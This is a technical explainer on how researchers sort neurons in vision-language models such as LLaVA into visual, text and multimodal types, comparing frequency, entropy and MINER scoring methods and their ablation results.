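# Sorting vision-language model neurons into visual, text and multimodal types

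## Image tokens, text tokens and neurons in a vision-language assistant

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes in a picture and text and writes text in reply. For example, given a photograph of a man and the question "What colour is his shirt?", it answers "Yellow." Open assistants of this kind are commonly built on an ordinary language model that learned from text alone before it learned to accept pictures. The picture and the question pass through the same layers and weights, so since 2023 researchers have studied whether the individual units in those layers, called neurons, respond to the picture, the words or both.

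Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) use the terms visual neurons, text neurons and multimodal neurons in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*. Other groups use the same names but identify the neurons in different ways, so their sets may not match. Following one picture and one question through a model helps show why. The usual example is LLaVA, an open assistant from 2023 that newer models have long surpassed but that has a simple design.

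### From a picture to 576 tokens

In LLaVA, a vision encoder turns the picture into vectors (lists of numbers), and a projector converts those vectors into a form that the language model, here called the language backbone, can take in. The original version, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), took its encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, and used a single matrix as the projector. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the matrix with a small two-layer network and raised the picture's resolution to 336 by 336 pixels. The resulting model, LLaVA-1.5, has as its backbone Vicuna, a descendant of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 or 13 billion parameters.

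Liu and colleagues use the photograph of the man as an example. The encoder divides it into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 pixels wide. In the 7B model, the encoder has 24 layers and the backbone has 32, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). The encoder outputs 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, and the projector converts each one to the backbone's width. *X-LLaVA* (2024) gives this width as 5,120 numbers, which is the figure for the 13B version; the 7B version uses shorter vectors. The 576 projected vectors are the image tokens. None of them stands for a word, but each is the same length as a word's vector, so the backbone can process it in the same way.

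The question needs less processing than the image. The model splits it into words and word pieces and looks up a learned vector for each. These vectors are the text tokens. The model then joins everything into one sequence, usually with a stock preamble first, then the image tokens, the question, and a few tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. For a question of a dozen words, the image tokens outnumber the question's tokens by tens to one. Researchers counting how often a neuron fires therefore have to count image and text tokens separately, or the image tokens will dominate the totals. The imbalance also differs between models. Google's Gemma 3, for example, converts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 256 image tokens, according to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

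LLaVA-1.5's backbone was trained on text before it received any image tokens. Two further training stages followed. The first used about 558,000 image-text pairs to align the projected image vectors with the backbone's word vectors, and the second used about 665,000 examples to teach the model to follow instructions about pictures. A visual neuron in LLaVA is therefore a unit from a language model that now responds to image patches, whatever it did before.

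### What a neuron is, and what its activation is

Each of the 32 layers does two things. Attention moves information between positions in the sequence. A feed-forward network then works on each position by itself, and the neurons are in this second part. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, write the feed-forward step at layer $l$ as

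$$m^l = W_{\text{out}}^l\,\sigma\big(W_{\text{in}}^l(a^l + h^{l-1})\big)$$

Here $h^{l-1}$ is the vector from the layer below, $a^l$ is what attention adds to it, and $\sigma$ is the activation function, which the network applies to each number separately. The network adds the result $m^l$ to the residual stream, the running sum that carries information up through the layers. The $i$-th entry of the vector $\sigma(W_{\text{in}}^l(\dots))$ is the activation of neuron $i$. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{in}}$ determines which incoming vectors make that entry large. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{out}}$ is the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream, scaled by its activation.

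The model applies the same weights at every position, so a neuron has one activation per token. For the shirt question, each neuron has 576 activations on image patches and a few dozen on text tokens.

The LLaMA family uses a more complicated version. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested feed-forward layers with a gate, in which two input matrices read the same vector and the layer multiplies their results entry by entry:

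$$\text{FFN}(x) = \big(\text{Swish}(xW)\otimes xV\big)W_2,\qquad \text{Swish}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The gated layers predicted text a little better than plain ones of equal size. Shazeer had no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". Three matrices take more room than two, so he cut the number of hidden units by a third to keep the size constant. LLaVA's backbone has this gated form, as the formula in *Language-Specific Layer Matters* (2025) shows. For a single neuron, Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, write the vector that it adds to the residual stream as

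$$\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x)\,w_{\text{out}}$$

In a gated layer, "activation" can mean either the gate's output, $\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)$, or the product of gate and input, which scales $w_{\text{out}}$. Xu and colleagues record the output of the activation function, which, read literally, is the gate's output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the values just before the last matrix, which are the products. The formula from Pan and colleagues has no gate, although Vicuna has one, so it doesn't show which of the two they mean.

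The gate's output can differ greatly from its product with $w_{\text{in}}\cdot x$. Suppose $w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x$ is 3, which makes the gate's output about 2.9. If $w_{\text{in}}\cdot x$ is 0.01, the product is about 0.03 and the neuron contributes almost nothing. If $w_{\text{in}}\cdot x$ is −2, the product is about −5.7 and the neuron subtracts about 5.7 times its output vector. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that strong activations of either sign do occur in such models.

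For example, one neuron in the final layer of OLMo-7B, a text-only model from 2024, has an output vector that points towards the word "again". Gerstner and Schütze ran the model on about 20 million tokens of text. On 67.7% of them, the neuron's gate was positive and the other factor negative, so their product was negative and the neuron added the reverse of its output vector. On 17.34%, both factors were negative, so the product was positive. The largest of these activations came where "again" was a likely next word, for instance after "once". A rule that counts a neuron as firing only when its gate is above zero would miss these cases, where this neuron is easiest to understand.

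Counting positive products has a different drawback. Gerstner and Schütze note that reversing the signs of $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ together leaves the neuron's effect on the model unchanged, but it flips the sign of the product at every token. A neuron whose product is positive on 90% of image tokens is therefore equivalent to one whose product is positive on 10%. The gate's sign is unaffected by this reversal, but it doesn't show whether the neuron adds or subtracts $w_{\text{out}}$. Researchers therefore need to define what counts as firing before they set a threshold for how often a neuron fires on image tokens.

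Xu and colleagues count 11,008 neurons in each of the 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5 7B, or 352,256 in all. Other papers count differently. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) also counts the rows and columns of the attention matrices as neurons. Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at two positions as two separate nodes, so a single neuron in LLaVA-1.5 would yield 576 nodes from the image alone.

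Researchers dispute whether single neurons are the right units to label, since many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. Arora and colleagues offer some support for using neurons, having found that roughly 200 neuron activations in Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model from 2024, were enough to reproduce almost all of the model's preference for the right verb form on a test of subject-verb agreement. However, this task is narrow and involves no images.

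### Attention carries the picture into the words

An activation on a text token may reflect the word itself, the words before it, the picture, or some combination, because attention mixes in information from earlier positions and the image tokens usually come before the question. This is possible from the first layer, since attention comes before the feed-forward network within each layer. In a backbone like Vicuna, a position can't attend to later ones, so an activation on an image token reflects the picture and perhaps the preamble, but not a question that comes after it.

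Experiments on LLaVA models confirm that image information transfers to the question's positions and that answers depend on this transfer. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) cut the attention links from the question's positions to the image's positions in LLaVA-1.5-7B and other models, and measured how the probability of the answer changed on six question-answering tasks. It concluded that information about the whole image enters the question's positions first, followed by details relevant to the question. In the middle layers, it found, the combined information moves to the last position, where the model produces its answer.

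Later papers describe the route differently. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) disabled the transfer in one attention head at a time by replacing what the head reads from the image with baseline values. It found that the question's meaning first reaches the tokens that announce the assistant's turn, the word "ASSISTANT" and the colon after it, and that image information reaches those tokens afterwards. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes mediation through text as something only some tasks rely on, and cites work by Kaduri and colleagues (2025) in which text tokens held enough information about the whole image for the model to describe it. These accounts differ on the path and the timing, but in all of them visual information ends up at text positions.

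A neuron that fires on both image and text tokens is hard to label. One example from Xu and colleagues pairs a picture of a pile of pink doughnuts with a description that names them. A neuron that fires on both the doughnut patches and the word "doughnuts" may recognise one concept in two forms, or it may be responding to the picture both times, since the vector at the word may already contain visual information about the doughnuts. Activations recorded with the picture present cannot separate the two cases, so one has to run the words without it.

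### Where the phrase "multimodal neuron" comes from

The phrase "multimodal neuron" entered AI research from neuroscience. In 2005 a letter in *Nature* described cells in the human brain that responded to photographs, drawings and the written name of one particular person, such as Halle Berry. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, reported units in CLIP that behave similarly. The best-known unit responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to comics and drawings of the character, and to the written word "spider". By contrast, the person detector in an older image classifier responded to photographed faces but hardly at all to drawn ones or to text.

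The researchers examined each neuron using the images that most activated it, synthetic images optimised to activate it, and English words rendered as pictures. Of 50 neurons sampled from the final convolutional layer of CLIP's vision side, they judged 76% interpretable, 18% polysemantic and 6% as yet uninterpretable. They also found that text written on a picture could override its visual content. With "iPod" written eight times over a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that CLIP can often tell when a photograph comes from San Francisco, but that the researchers found no San Francisco neuron and suspected that the information is spread over many units.

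"Multimodal" means different things for neurons in CLIP and LLaVA. CLIP has two separate networks, one for pictures and one for captions, and its training pulls matching pairs together. It scores how well a picture and a caption fit but doesn't generate text. Goh and colleagues studied only the picture network, which receives no text tokens, so the "text" its neurons respond to is lettering inside an image. LLaVA uses a CLIP picture network as its encoder, but later studies sort neurons in the backbone, which receives both image patches and typed words as tokens. A backbone neuron that behaved like the Spider-Man unit, firing on photographs, drawings and lettering but never on a typed word, would count as a visual neuron when sorted by token type.

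### Three questions behind one label

By 2023 researchers had carried the phrase over to language backbones, and there it came to cover answers to different questions.

**Which tokens does the neuron fire on?** Xu and colleagues answer this by comparing the neuron's activations on image tokens and text tokens. Of the questions, this one takes the least work to answer, because an ordinary run of the model supplies the data. It is also the one whose answer is harder to interpret because attention mixes information between tokens.

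To find out which input a neuron needs, one has to change the input. In *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask a model about the same fact under three conditions: with text alone, with a picture and a question that says only something like "the person in the image", and with both the picture and the name. They then compare which neurons matter most under each condition.

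Pan and colleagues identify multimodal neurons by the words those neurons promote. They multiply a neuron's activation by its output weights to measure how much it raises the score of a given word, and they call the neuron multimodal if it ranks near the top for a noun the model writes about a picture. Fu and colleagues use the same measure to rank neurons, so their labels depend on both input and output.

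Suppose a neuron fires on the colon just before the model answers "Yellow", stops firing when the photograph is missing, and raises the score of "yellow". It is a text neuron if classified by the tokens it fires on, but a visual neuron if classified by the input it depends on. Pan and colleagues would call it multimodal if its contribution score ranked high enough. Suppose another neuron fires only on the patches that show the shirt. It is visual by the first test and very likely by the second. Yet its contribution score is zero, because Pan and colleagues compute the score only from activations at the last token, and this neuron's output at the patches can reach the answer only through attention in later layers.

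## Sorting neurons by how often they fire and by the entropy of those rates

The most direct way to learn which tokens a neuron fires on is to count them. Researchers run the model on many pictures and texts and record, for each neuron, the fraction of image tokens and the fraction of text tokens on which its activation is above zero. These fractions are the neuron's activation frequencies:

$$f_{\text{img}}=\frac{\text{image tokens with activation}>0}{\text{all image tokens}},\qquad f_{\text{txt}}=\frac{\text{text tokens with activation}>0}{\text{all text tokens}}$$

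In LLaVA-1.5, a neuron that fires on 230 of a picture's 576 patches has an $f_{\text{img}}$ of 0.40 for that picture. A question has far fewer tokens, so $f_{\text{txt}}$ is less reliable. If the neuron fires on 2 of a question's 20 tokens, $f_{\text{txt}}$ is 0.10, and one more firing would raise it to 0.15. A stable estimate of $f_{\text{txt}}$ therefore requires tokens from many inputs.

Counting a neuron as firing when its activation is above zero is a convention from older networks, whose activation function, ReLU, replaced every negative number with zero, so a neuron was either on or off. The Swish function in LLaVA's backbone lets small negative values through, down to about −0.28, so a neuron below zero still has some output. Firing frequency also ignores the size of an activation, so 0.02 counts as much as 5.

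### An entropy score for languages

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) used such frequencies to sort neurons in *Language-Specific Neurons*. They were looking for neurons that serve particular languages in text-only models, mainly Meta's LLaMA-2 from 2023 and BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022. They counted a neuron as activated when its gate output was above zero. *Language-Specific Layer Matters* later used the same rule to study languages in LLaVA-type models.

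The method starts from Wikipedia text, with 100 million tokens per language. For each neuron, Tang and colleagues measure the activation frequency $p_k$ in each language $k$, divide by the sum so that the shares add up to 1, and compute the entropy of the shares:

$$p'_k=\frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j},\qquad H=-\sum_k p'_k\ln p'_k$$

Entropy here measures how evenly a neuron's firing is spread across the languages. It is 0 for a neuron that fires in only one language and $\ln 7$, or about 1.95, for a neuron that fires equally often in all seven languages used with LLaMA-2.

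Tang and colleagues keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. They also require each neuron's firing frequency in at least one language to exceed the 95th percentile of all the frequencies they measured. In LLaMA-2 70B that cut-off was 0.515, so every selected neuron fires on more than half the tokens of at least one language. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) first discards the neurons that are weak in every language, then ranks the rest. It varies the share it keeps from 1% to 5%.

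A neuron counts as specific to each language in which it passes the cut-off, so it can be "specific" to several at once, as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out. Tang and colleagues found an overlap of about 25% between their Chinese and Japanese neurons.

To test the selection, they set the chosen neurons' activations to zero and had GPT-4 grade LLaMA-2 70B's answers out of 10. Zeroing the Chinese neurons lowered the score for Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46, while zeroing random neurons left it at 4.18. Related languages were harder to separate. Zeroing the French neurons lowered the French score from 4.19 to 2.50, but it also lowered the Spanish score from 3.51 to 2.29. In the smaller LLaMA-2 7B, a variant that selected neurons by mean activation instead of frequency did more damage to languages other than the intended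 one.

Frequency and entropy therefore identify neurons that matter for a language, but frequency may not be the best score for separating visual neurons from text neurons. *MINER* (2024), a study of modality-specific neurons, compared it with other scores.

### From seven languages to two modalities

With image tokens and text tokens in place of languages, the formulas become

$$q_{\text{img}}=\frac{f_{\text{img}}}{f_{\text{img}}+f_{\text{txt}}},\qquad q_{\text{txt}}=1-q_{\text{img}}$$

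$$H=-(q_{\text{img}}\ln q_{\text{img}}+q_{\text{txt}}\ln q_{\text{txt}})$$

This quantity is the modality entropy. Its maximum, $\ln 2$ or 0.693, belongs to neurons that fire equally often on both kinds of token.

The two-modality version is an adaptation. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applies the original method to programming languages, and *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) applies it to writing systems. But no published study seems to have computed a backbone neuron's entropy over image and text tokens. Recent work on modalities uses other scores. Fu and colleagues rank neurons by contribution score. Lin, Yang and colleagues' *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) ranks them by how far their mean activation for one label, such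 as "angry", exceeds their mean for the other labels.

Take a neuron that fires on 40% of image tokens and 10% of text tokens. Its shares are 0.8 and 0.2, so

$$H=-(0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2)=0.179+0.322=0.50$$

A neuron with frequencies of 0.04 and 0.01 has the same shares and therefore the same entropy, although it fires on only one image patch in 25. Dividing by the sum removes all information about how often a neuron fires.

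| $f_{\text{img}}$ | $f_{\text{txt}}$ | $q_{\text{img}}$ | $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

The neuron in the last row fired on one image patch in ten thousand and has the lowest possible entropy. Without a second filter, neurons like this would fill the top of any list of selective neurons. A minimum frequency of 0.30 would remove it and would also separate the first neuron from the second.

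Tang and colleagues' cut-off of 0.515 would exclude both of those neurons, but that value came from one text-only model. The two-modality version would need a new percentile calculated from image and text frequencies. If neurons generally fire more often on image tokens than on text tokens, a single cut-off based on the pooled frequencies will admit more visual neurons than text neurons. Calculating a separate percentile for each modality would avoid that.

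The third row has the same entropy as the first, although its neuron prefers text. With two modalities, entropy depends only on the distance between $q_{\text{img}}$ and one half, so it gives less information than $q_{\text{img}}$, which also shows which modality the neuron prefers. Entropy is useful for seven languages because it summarizes seven shares in one number.

High entropy is also a weak basis for calling a neuron multimodal. A neuron that fires on half of all tokens regardless of their content has the maximum entropy, and so does one that fires rarely but equally often on patches showing a dog and on the word "dog".

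### Image domains in MMNeuron

Huo, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *MMNeuron*, came closest to the two-modality version. They replaced the languages with five image domains: everyday scenes, medical images, documents, driving and satellite pictures. They studied LLaVA-NeXT (2024) and InstructBLIP (2023), two assistants with 7-billion-parameter Vicuna backbones. They ran image-question pairs from each domain through the models, measured how often each neuron fired and computed the entropy of those rates across the five domains. They then kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, selecting separately in the vision encoder, the connecting module and the backbone.

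Huo and colleagues calculate how often each neuron fires across all the tokens of an image-question pair, counting image patches and question words together. A "driving" neuron in the backbone may therefore respond to roads or to the way people phrase questions about driving. They suspected that phrasing was the reason in InstructBLIP, because its backbone had more neurons for driving (1,567) than for any other domain, while driving ranked only fourth of five in its vision encoder. The method thus sorts neurons by domain without showing whether they respond to the picture or the words.

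Switching these neurons off had much less effect than in the language experiments. Zeroing the satellite neurons in LLaVA-NeXT's backbone lowered accuracy on satellite questions from 42.5% to 41.0%, and zeroing the driving neurons raised the driving score from 20.6 to 24.2. Switching off the domain neurons in all modules changed LLaVA-NeXT's final hidden states by 17% to 50% but barely affected the answers. Huo and colleagues conclude that the models do not fully use domain-specific information.

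Their breakdown weakens that argument for the backbone. Nearly all of the change came from the vision encoder, and switching off only the selected neurons in the backbone changed the final states by 0.10% or less. A simpler explanation is that these neurons do very little.

### How the cut-off sets the count

The neuron totals in these studies depend on cut-offs the researchers chose, so they don't measure how specialised a model is. Tang and colleagues report around 23,000 language-specific neurons among the 2.29 million in LLaMA-2 70B, which is the 1% they had decided to keep. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Namazifard and Galke, 2025) adapts the method to cultures and states that it aims for exactly 1%. It reports 3,523 neurons in Llama-2-7B, which is 1% of the total. A 5% cut-off would have given about five times as many in the same model. Fu and colleagues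 fix the number directly, at 50, 100 or 1,000 neurons.

The second cut-off is also relative, because 5% of all measured frequencies lie above the 95th percentile by definition. With two modalities, each neuron has two frequencies, so between 5% and 10% of neurons will pass in any model.

A fixed percentile doesn't determine how the selected neurons divide among the types, but that division can change with the cut-off. Huo and colleagues repeated their selection at 5%. In LLaVA-NeXT's backbone, satellite neurons outnumbered document neurons by 2,120 to 423 (about five to one) at the original cut-off, but by 12,893 to 7,445 (less than two to one) at 5%. In InstructBLIP's backbone, the domain with the most neurons changed from driving to satellite pictures.

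The word "specific" also loses much of its meaning when 5% of neurons are selected. The five domain counts for LLaVA-NeXT's backbone then add up to 52,278, while 5% of its neurons is about 17,600, so the average selected neuron counts as specific to about three of the five domains.

Showing the whole distribution of shares before choosing any cut-off is more informative. Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026) did this for mixture-of-experts models in *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*. Each layer of such a model contains many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The researchers sampled 3,840 image patches and the same number of text tokens, then computed the share of each expert's activations that came from text. Because the two samples are the same size, this share is the same quantity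 as $q_{\text{txt}}$, measured on experts instead of neurons.

In Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B (2025), the distribution of experts by text share has two peaks, with 462 experts at 0–5% and 433 at 60–65%. The distribution in Kimi-VL (2025) is closer to a single peak. This difference between the models is a real finding, since no preset percentage produced it.

The Qwen result also shows a problem with ranking by entropy. A text share of 5% or less gives an entropy of at most 0.20, but a share of 60–65% gives 0.65 to 0.67, close to the maximum. Selecting the experts with the lowest entropy would therefore include some from the image peak and leave out the whole text peak. If neurons in an ordinary backbone are similarly lopsided, the method would return many visual neurons and few text neurons, even when many neurons lean moderately towards text.

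The distribution also depends on the units chosen. Studies of CLIP-type encoders apply similar scores to features, which are patterns extracted from many units at once. Researchers often extract them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as combinations of a few features. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) found that most features belonged strongly to either images or text, whereas *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* (2025) classed most features as cross-modal. Part of this difference may come from the extraction method. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) found that standard sparse autoencoders tend to learn separate features for each modality, while another method found more features that respond to both.

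### Frequency heatmaps for text, images and audio

Wu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Multimodal Processing*, compared firing frequencies across modalities without using entropy. Within each layer, they grouped neurons with similar input weights into clusters, which they call experts although the models have no router. They formed 256 clusters in each of the 32 layers of LLaVA-NeXT-Llama3-8B (2024) and 296 in each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (2025), which also accepts audio.

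A cluster's score at a token is the sum of its neurons' activations. Wu and colleagues standardise the scores within each layer, rank all the clusters in the model together, and count the top K% as active at that token. A cluster's activation frequency for a modality is the fraction of that modality's tokens on which it is active.

The researchers ran 10,000 samples of each modality separately: exam questions for text, pictures without instructions for vision, and recordings of people reading English aloud for audio. The text tokens therefore can't contain information from a picture, which removes the ambiguity that attention creates when both are present. However, the subject matter differs between the three sets, so some of the contrast may come from content rather than modality.

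The heatmaps show layers against clusters, with darker cells for higher frequencies. In LLaVA-NeXT, pictures activated clusters in layers 0 to 10 more often and more broadly than text did. The frequencies were similar in the middle layers, and in layers 25 to 31 pictures and text activated increasingly similar sets of clusters. In Qwen2.5-Omni's first few layers, stripes of clusters stayed almost inactive, and their positions changed with the modality. *MoEMB* (2026) reports a similar trend in a model with real experts. Most active experts in the early layers served mainly vision or text, and this separation faded with depth but returned in the last layer.

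Wu and colleagues activate the same number of clusters at every token, so the average frequency is K% for every modality. If pictures activate clusters in one region more often than average, they must activate clusters elsewhere less often. Their result for the early layers means that a larger share of the activity is in those layers for pictures than for text, but it can't show that pictures activate more of the model overall.

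They label clusters using fixed limits. A cluster is shared if its frequency is above 0.05 in every modality and no two frequencies differ by more than 0.1. It is specific to a modality if its frequency there is higher by at least about 0.1. These limits depend on the differences between frequencies, while entropy depends on their ratios, so a cluster with frequencies of 0.04 and 0.01 no longer gets a label.

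Fixed limits also let the proportions vary. Figures from the pruning experiments in the same study imply that shared clusters hold 82.0% of Qwen2.5-Omni's feed-forward parameters, against 6.3% for vision-specific, 4.3% for audio-specific and 3.9% for text-specific clusters. The 82% is hard to interpret because Wu and colleagues don't give K. If K were 5, the average cluster would barely reach the 0.05 floor, and if it were 30, the floor would exclude far fewer clusters.

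They suggest that vision-specific clusters are the most numerous because images produce more tokens. But they divide each neuron's firing count by the number of tokens in that modality, so extra tokens alone can't raise its firing frequency.

The pruning experiments also give some idea of what the clusters do. With only the shared clusters active, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 55.2% on MMStar, a test that requires looking at pictures, compared with 63.7% for the full model. Adding the vision-specific clusters raised the score to 63.2%, while adding the text-specific ones instead raised it to 59.3%. On GSM8K, which consists of school maths problems in text, the model scored 78.5% with the shared clusters alone and 84.3% with the text-specific clusters added. Adding the vision-specific clusters instead raised the score to 83.7%, even though they fire mostly on pictures and GSM8K has none. They hold more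 parameters than the text-specific clusters, which may account for part of their effect.

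## Scoring each neuron's importance for each modality

In October 2024, Huang and colleagues published *MINER*, which gives every neuron a score for each modality based on the size of its activations as well as how often it fires. It then selects the neurons with the highest scores. They tested it on two assistants from 2024: Qwen2-VL, which accepts text, images and video, and Qwen2-Audio, which accepts text and sound.

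The method splits the input tokens by modality, scores each neuron on each set of tokens, adds up the scores over many samples, and then selects the top neurons.

### Splitting the tokens

Huang and colleagues sort tokens into text, image, video and audio sets, plus a "special" set for the separators and placeholders that the model inserts. This doesn't separate the information in the tokens, because attention carries information from image tokens into text tokens. The researchers assume that most of the information in a set stays there, and that only a small part relevant to the question crosses over. In their example, a small part of the picture is enough to answer a question about a licence plate.

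To check the assumption, they ran Qwen2-VL on MSVD-QA, a set of questions about short videos, and added up the attention within and between token sets. Attention was far greater within sets than between them. But they measured this with the selected neurons switched off, which cut the model's accuracy on these questions from 51% to 32%.

The totals also favour attention within sets because each token's attention adds up to 1 and a video produces many more tokens than a question. Suppose 1,000 video tokens come first and 50 question tokens follow. The video tokens can't attend to a question that comes later, so nearly all their attention stays within the video. Even if every question token attended only to the video, attention between the sets would be 50 out of a total of 1,050, or about 5%.

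Even a small transfer of information from image tokens to text tokens can strongly affect performance. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) ranked image tokens by the strength of their attention links to text tokens. Blocking the weakest links hardly changed performance, while blocking the strongest made it considerably worse. This fits the idea that only a small part of the image information reaches the text tokens, but it also means that the part that does reach them affects the answer. Attention totals don't measure that effect. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) describes a more direct test, which is to suppress the 5, 20 or 50 attention heads that attend most to image tokens and measure how much worse the captions and answers become.

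Huang and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation of their method. It mostly affects the text scores, since a neuron with a high text score may be responding to something visual.

### Five ways to score a neuron

Let $h_1,\dots,h_I$ be a neuron's activations on the $I$ tokens of one modality in one sample. Three of the scores are

$$S_{\text{prob}}=\frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\mathbb{1}(h_i>0),\qquad S_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}h_i,\qquad S_{\text{max}}=\max_i h_i$$

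The symbol $\mathbb{1}(h_i>0)$ is 1 if the activation is above zero and 0 otherwise, so the probability score is the activation frequency under another name. The three scores can rank the same neurons in different orders. Take three neurons that are active on some of a picture's 500 tokens and have an activation of zero on the rest:

| Activations | Probability | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
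| 0.02 on 400 tokens | 0.80 | 0.016 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 on 100 tokens | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 6 on 5 tokens | 0.01 | 0.06 | 6 |

The first neuron ranks highest by probability, the second by mean and the third by maximum. If the picture shows a small dog in a large field, a neuron that detects dogs would resemble the third.

The other two scores weight each activation by attention, so that tokens with strong attention links count for more. One of them, which Huang and colleagues call Attn-Q, is

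$$S_{\text{attn}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{I}w_{ij}h_j,\qquad w_{ij}=\frac{e^{A_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{I}e^{A_{ik}}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the whole input and $A_{ij}$ is the attention from token $i$ to the $j$-th token of the modality. Attn-K instead uses the attention from the modality's tokens to token $i$.

Taken literally, these formulas give all tokens similar weights. The values $A_{ij}$ have already been through a softmax, which turns raw attention scores into shares between 0 and 1, and the formula for $w_{ij}$ applies a second one. Suppose one image token receives an attention of 0.5 and each of the other 499 receives 0.001. That token gets 500 times as much attention as any other but only about 1.65 times as much weight. Both attention-based scores should therefore rank neurons almost as the plain mean does.

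Huang and colleagues define the final score as a weighted sum of the five.

### Adding up and selecting

For each neuron and modality, the method adds the scores from all the samples. The mean score is an average over tokens, so a long video has no more influence than a short one. *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision Language Models* (2026) similarly averages whole layers' outputs within each example, then across examples, to stop large images from dominating.

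The maximum is not corrected for the number of tokens. The largest of 1,000 activations will usually exceed the largest of 20, so image and video tokens, which are more numerous, tend to produce higher maximum scores than text. Adding scores across samples instead of averaging them also favours modalities that occur in more samples. Both effects matter when the selection strategy ranks scores from all modalities in one list.

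There are four strategies. The right-hand column below shows what each would select when choosing 2% of neurons for three modalities. It assumes a backbone the size of LLaVA-1.5 7B, with 352,256 neurons in 32 layers.

| Strategy | Selection |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 73 neurons for each modality in every layer |
| Layer-adaptive, modality-uniform (LA-MU) | 2,348 for each modality, from any layer |
| Layer-uniform, modality-adaptive (LU-MA) | 220 in each layer, for any modality |
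| Adaptive | the 7,045 highest scores anywhere |

A neuron can rank high for several modalities, so there may be fewer distinct neurons than places in the rankings. Most of the selected neurons were in the early layers.

### Switching off 2% of Qwen2-VL's neurons

To test whether the selected neurons matter, Huang and colleagues set those neurons' outputs to zero and retested the model. They selected neurons using each of the 15 possible combinations of four datasets: MSVD-QA, TextVQA (questions about writing in pictures), COCO (captions for photographs) and MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions with no pictures). Unless they state otherwise, they zeroed the neurons selected for every modality together.

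| Data used to select neurons | TextVQA | COCO caption similarity | MMLU | MSVD-QA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none switched off | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| TextVQA | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| COCO | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| MMLU | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| MSVD-QA | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| MMLU and MSVD-QA | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
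| all four | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

Switching off the selected neurons lowered the average score from 0.56 to as low as 0.24. In a separate comparison on one task, switching off a random 2% of neurons left the score at 0.89 or 0.90, compared with 0.90 for the intact model. The selected neurons therefore matter more than random ones.

However, the average covers six measures, and three of them grade the captions. When the neurons selected on TextVQA were switched off, the caption measures accounted for nearly four-fifths of the drop in the average, while accuracy on TextVQA itself fell only from 0.90 to 0.75. The result also depends on the share of neurons switched off. Switching off 1% had little effect and 5% nearly destroyed the model's performance, so the researchers chose 2% as a balance.

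Random neurons are a weak control because the method picks neurons with large activations, and zeroing a large activation changes the model's internal state more than zeroing a typical one. A stricter control would use neurons with equally large activations, selected without regard to modality. Huang and colleagues came close to this by pooling all the tokens into one set and using it to select neurons. These neurons mattered less than those selected with separate sets, which is some evidence that splitting the tokens helps.

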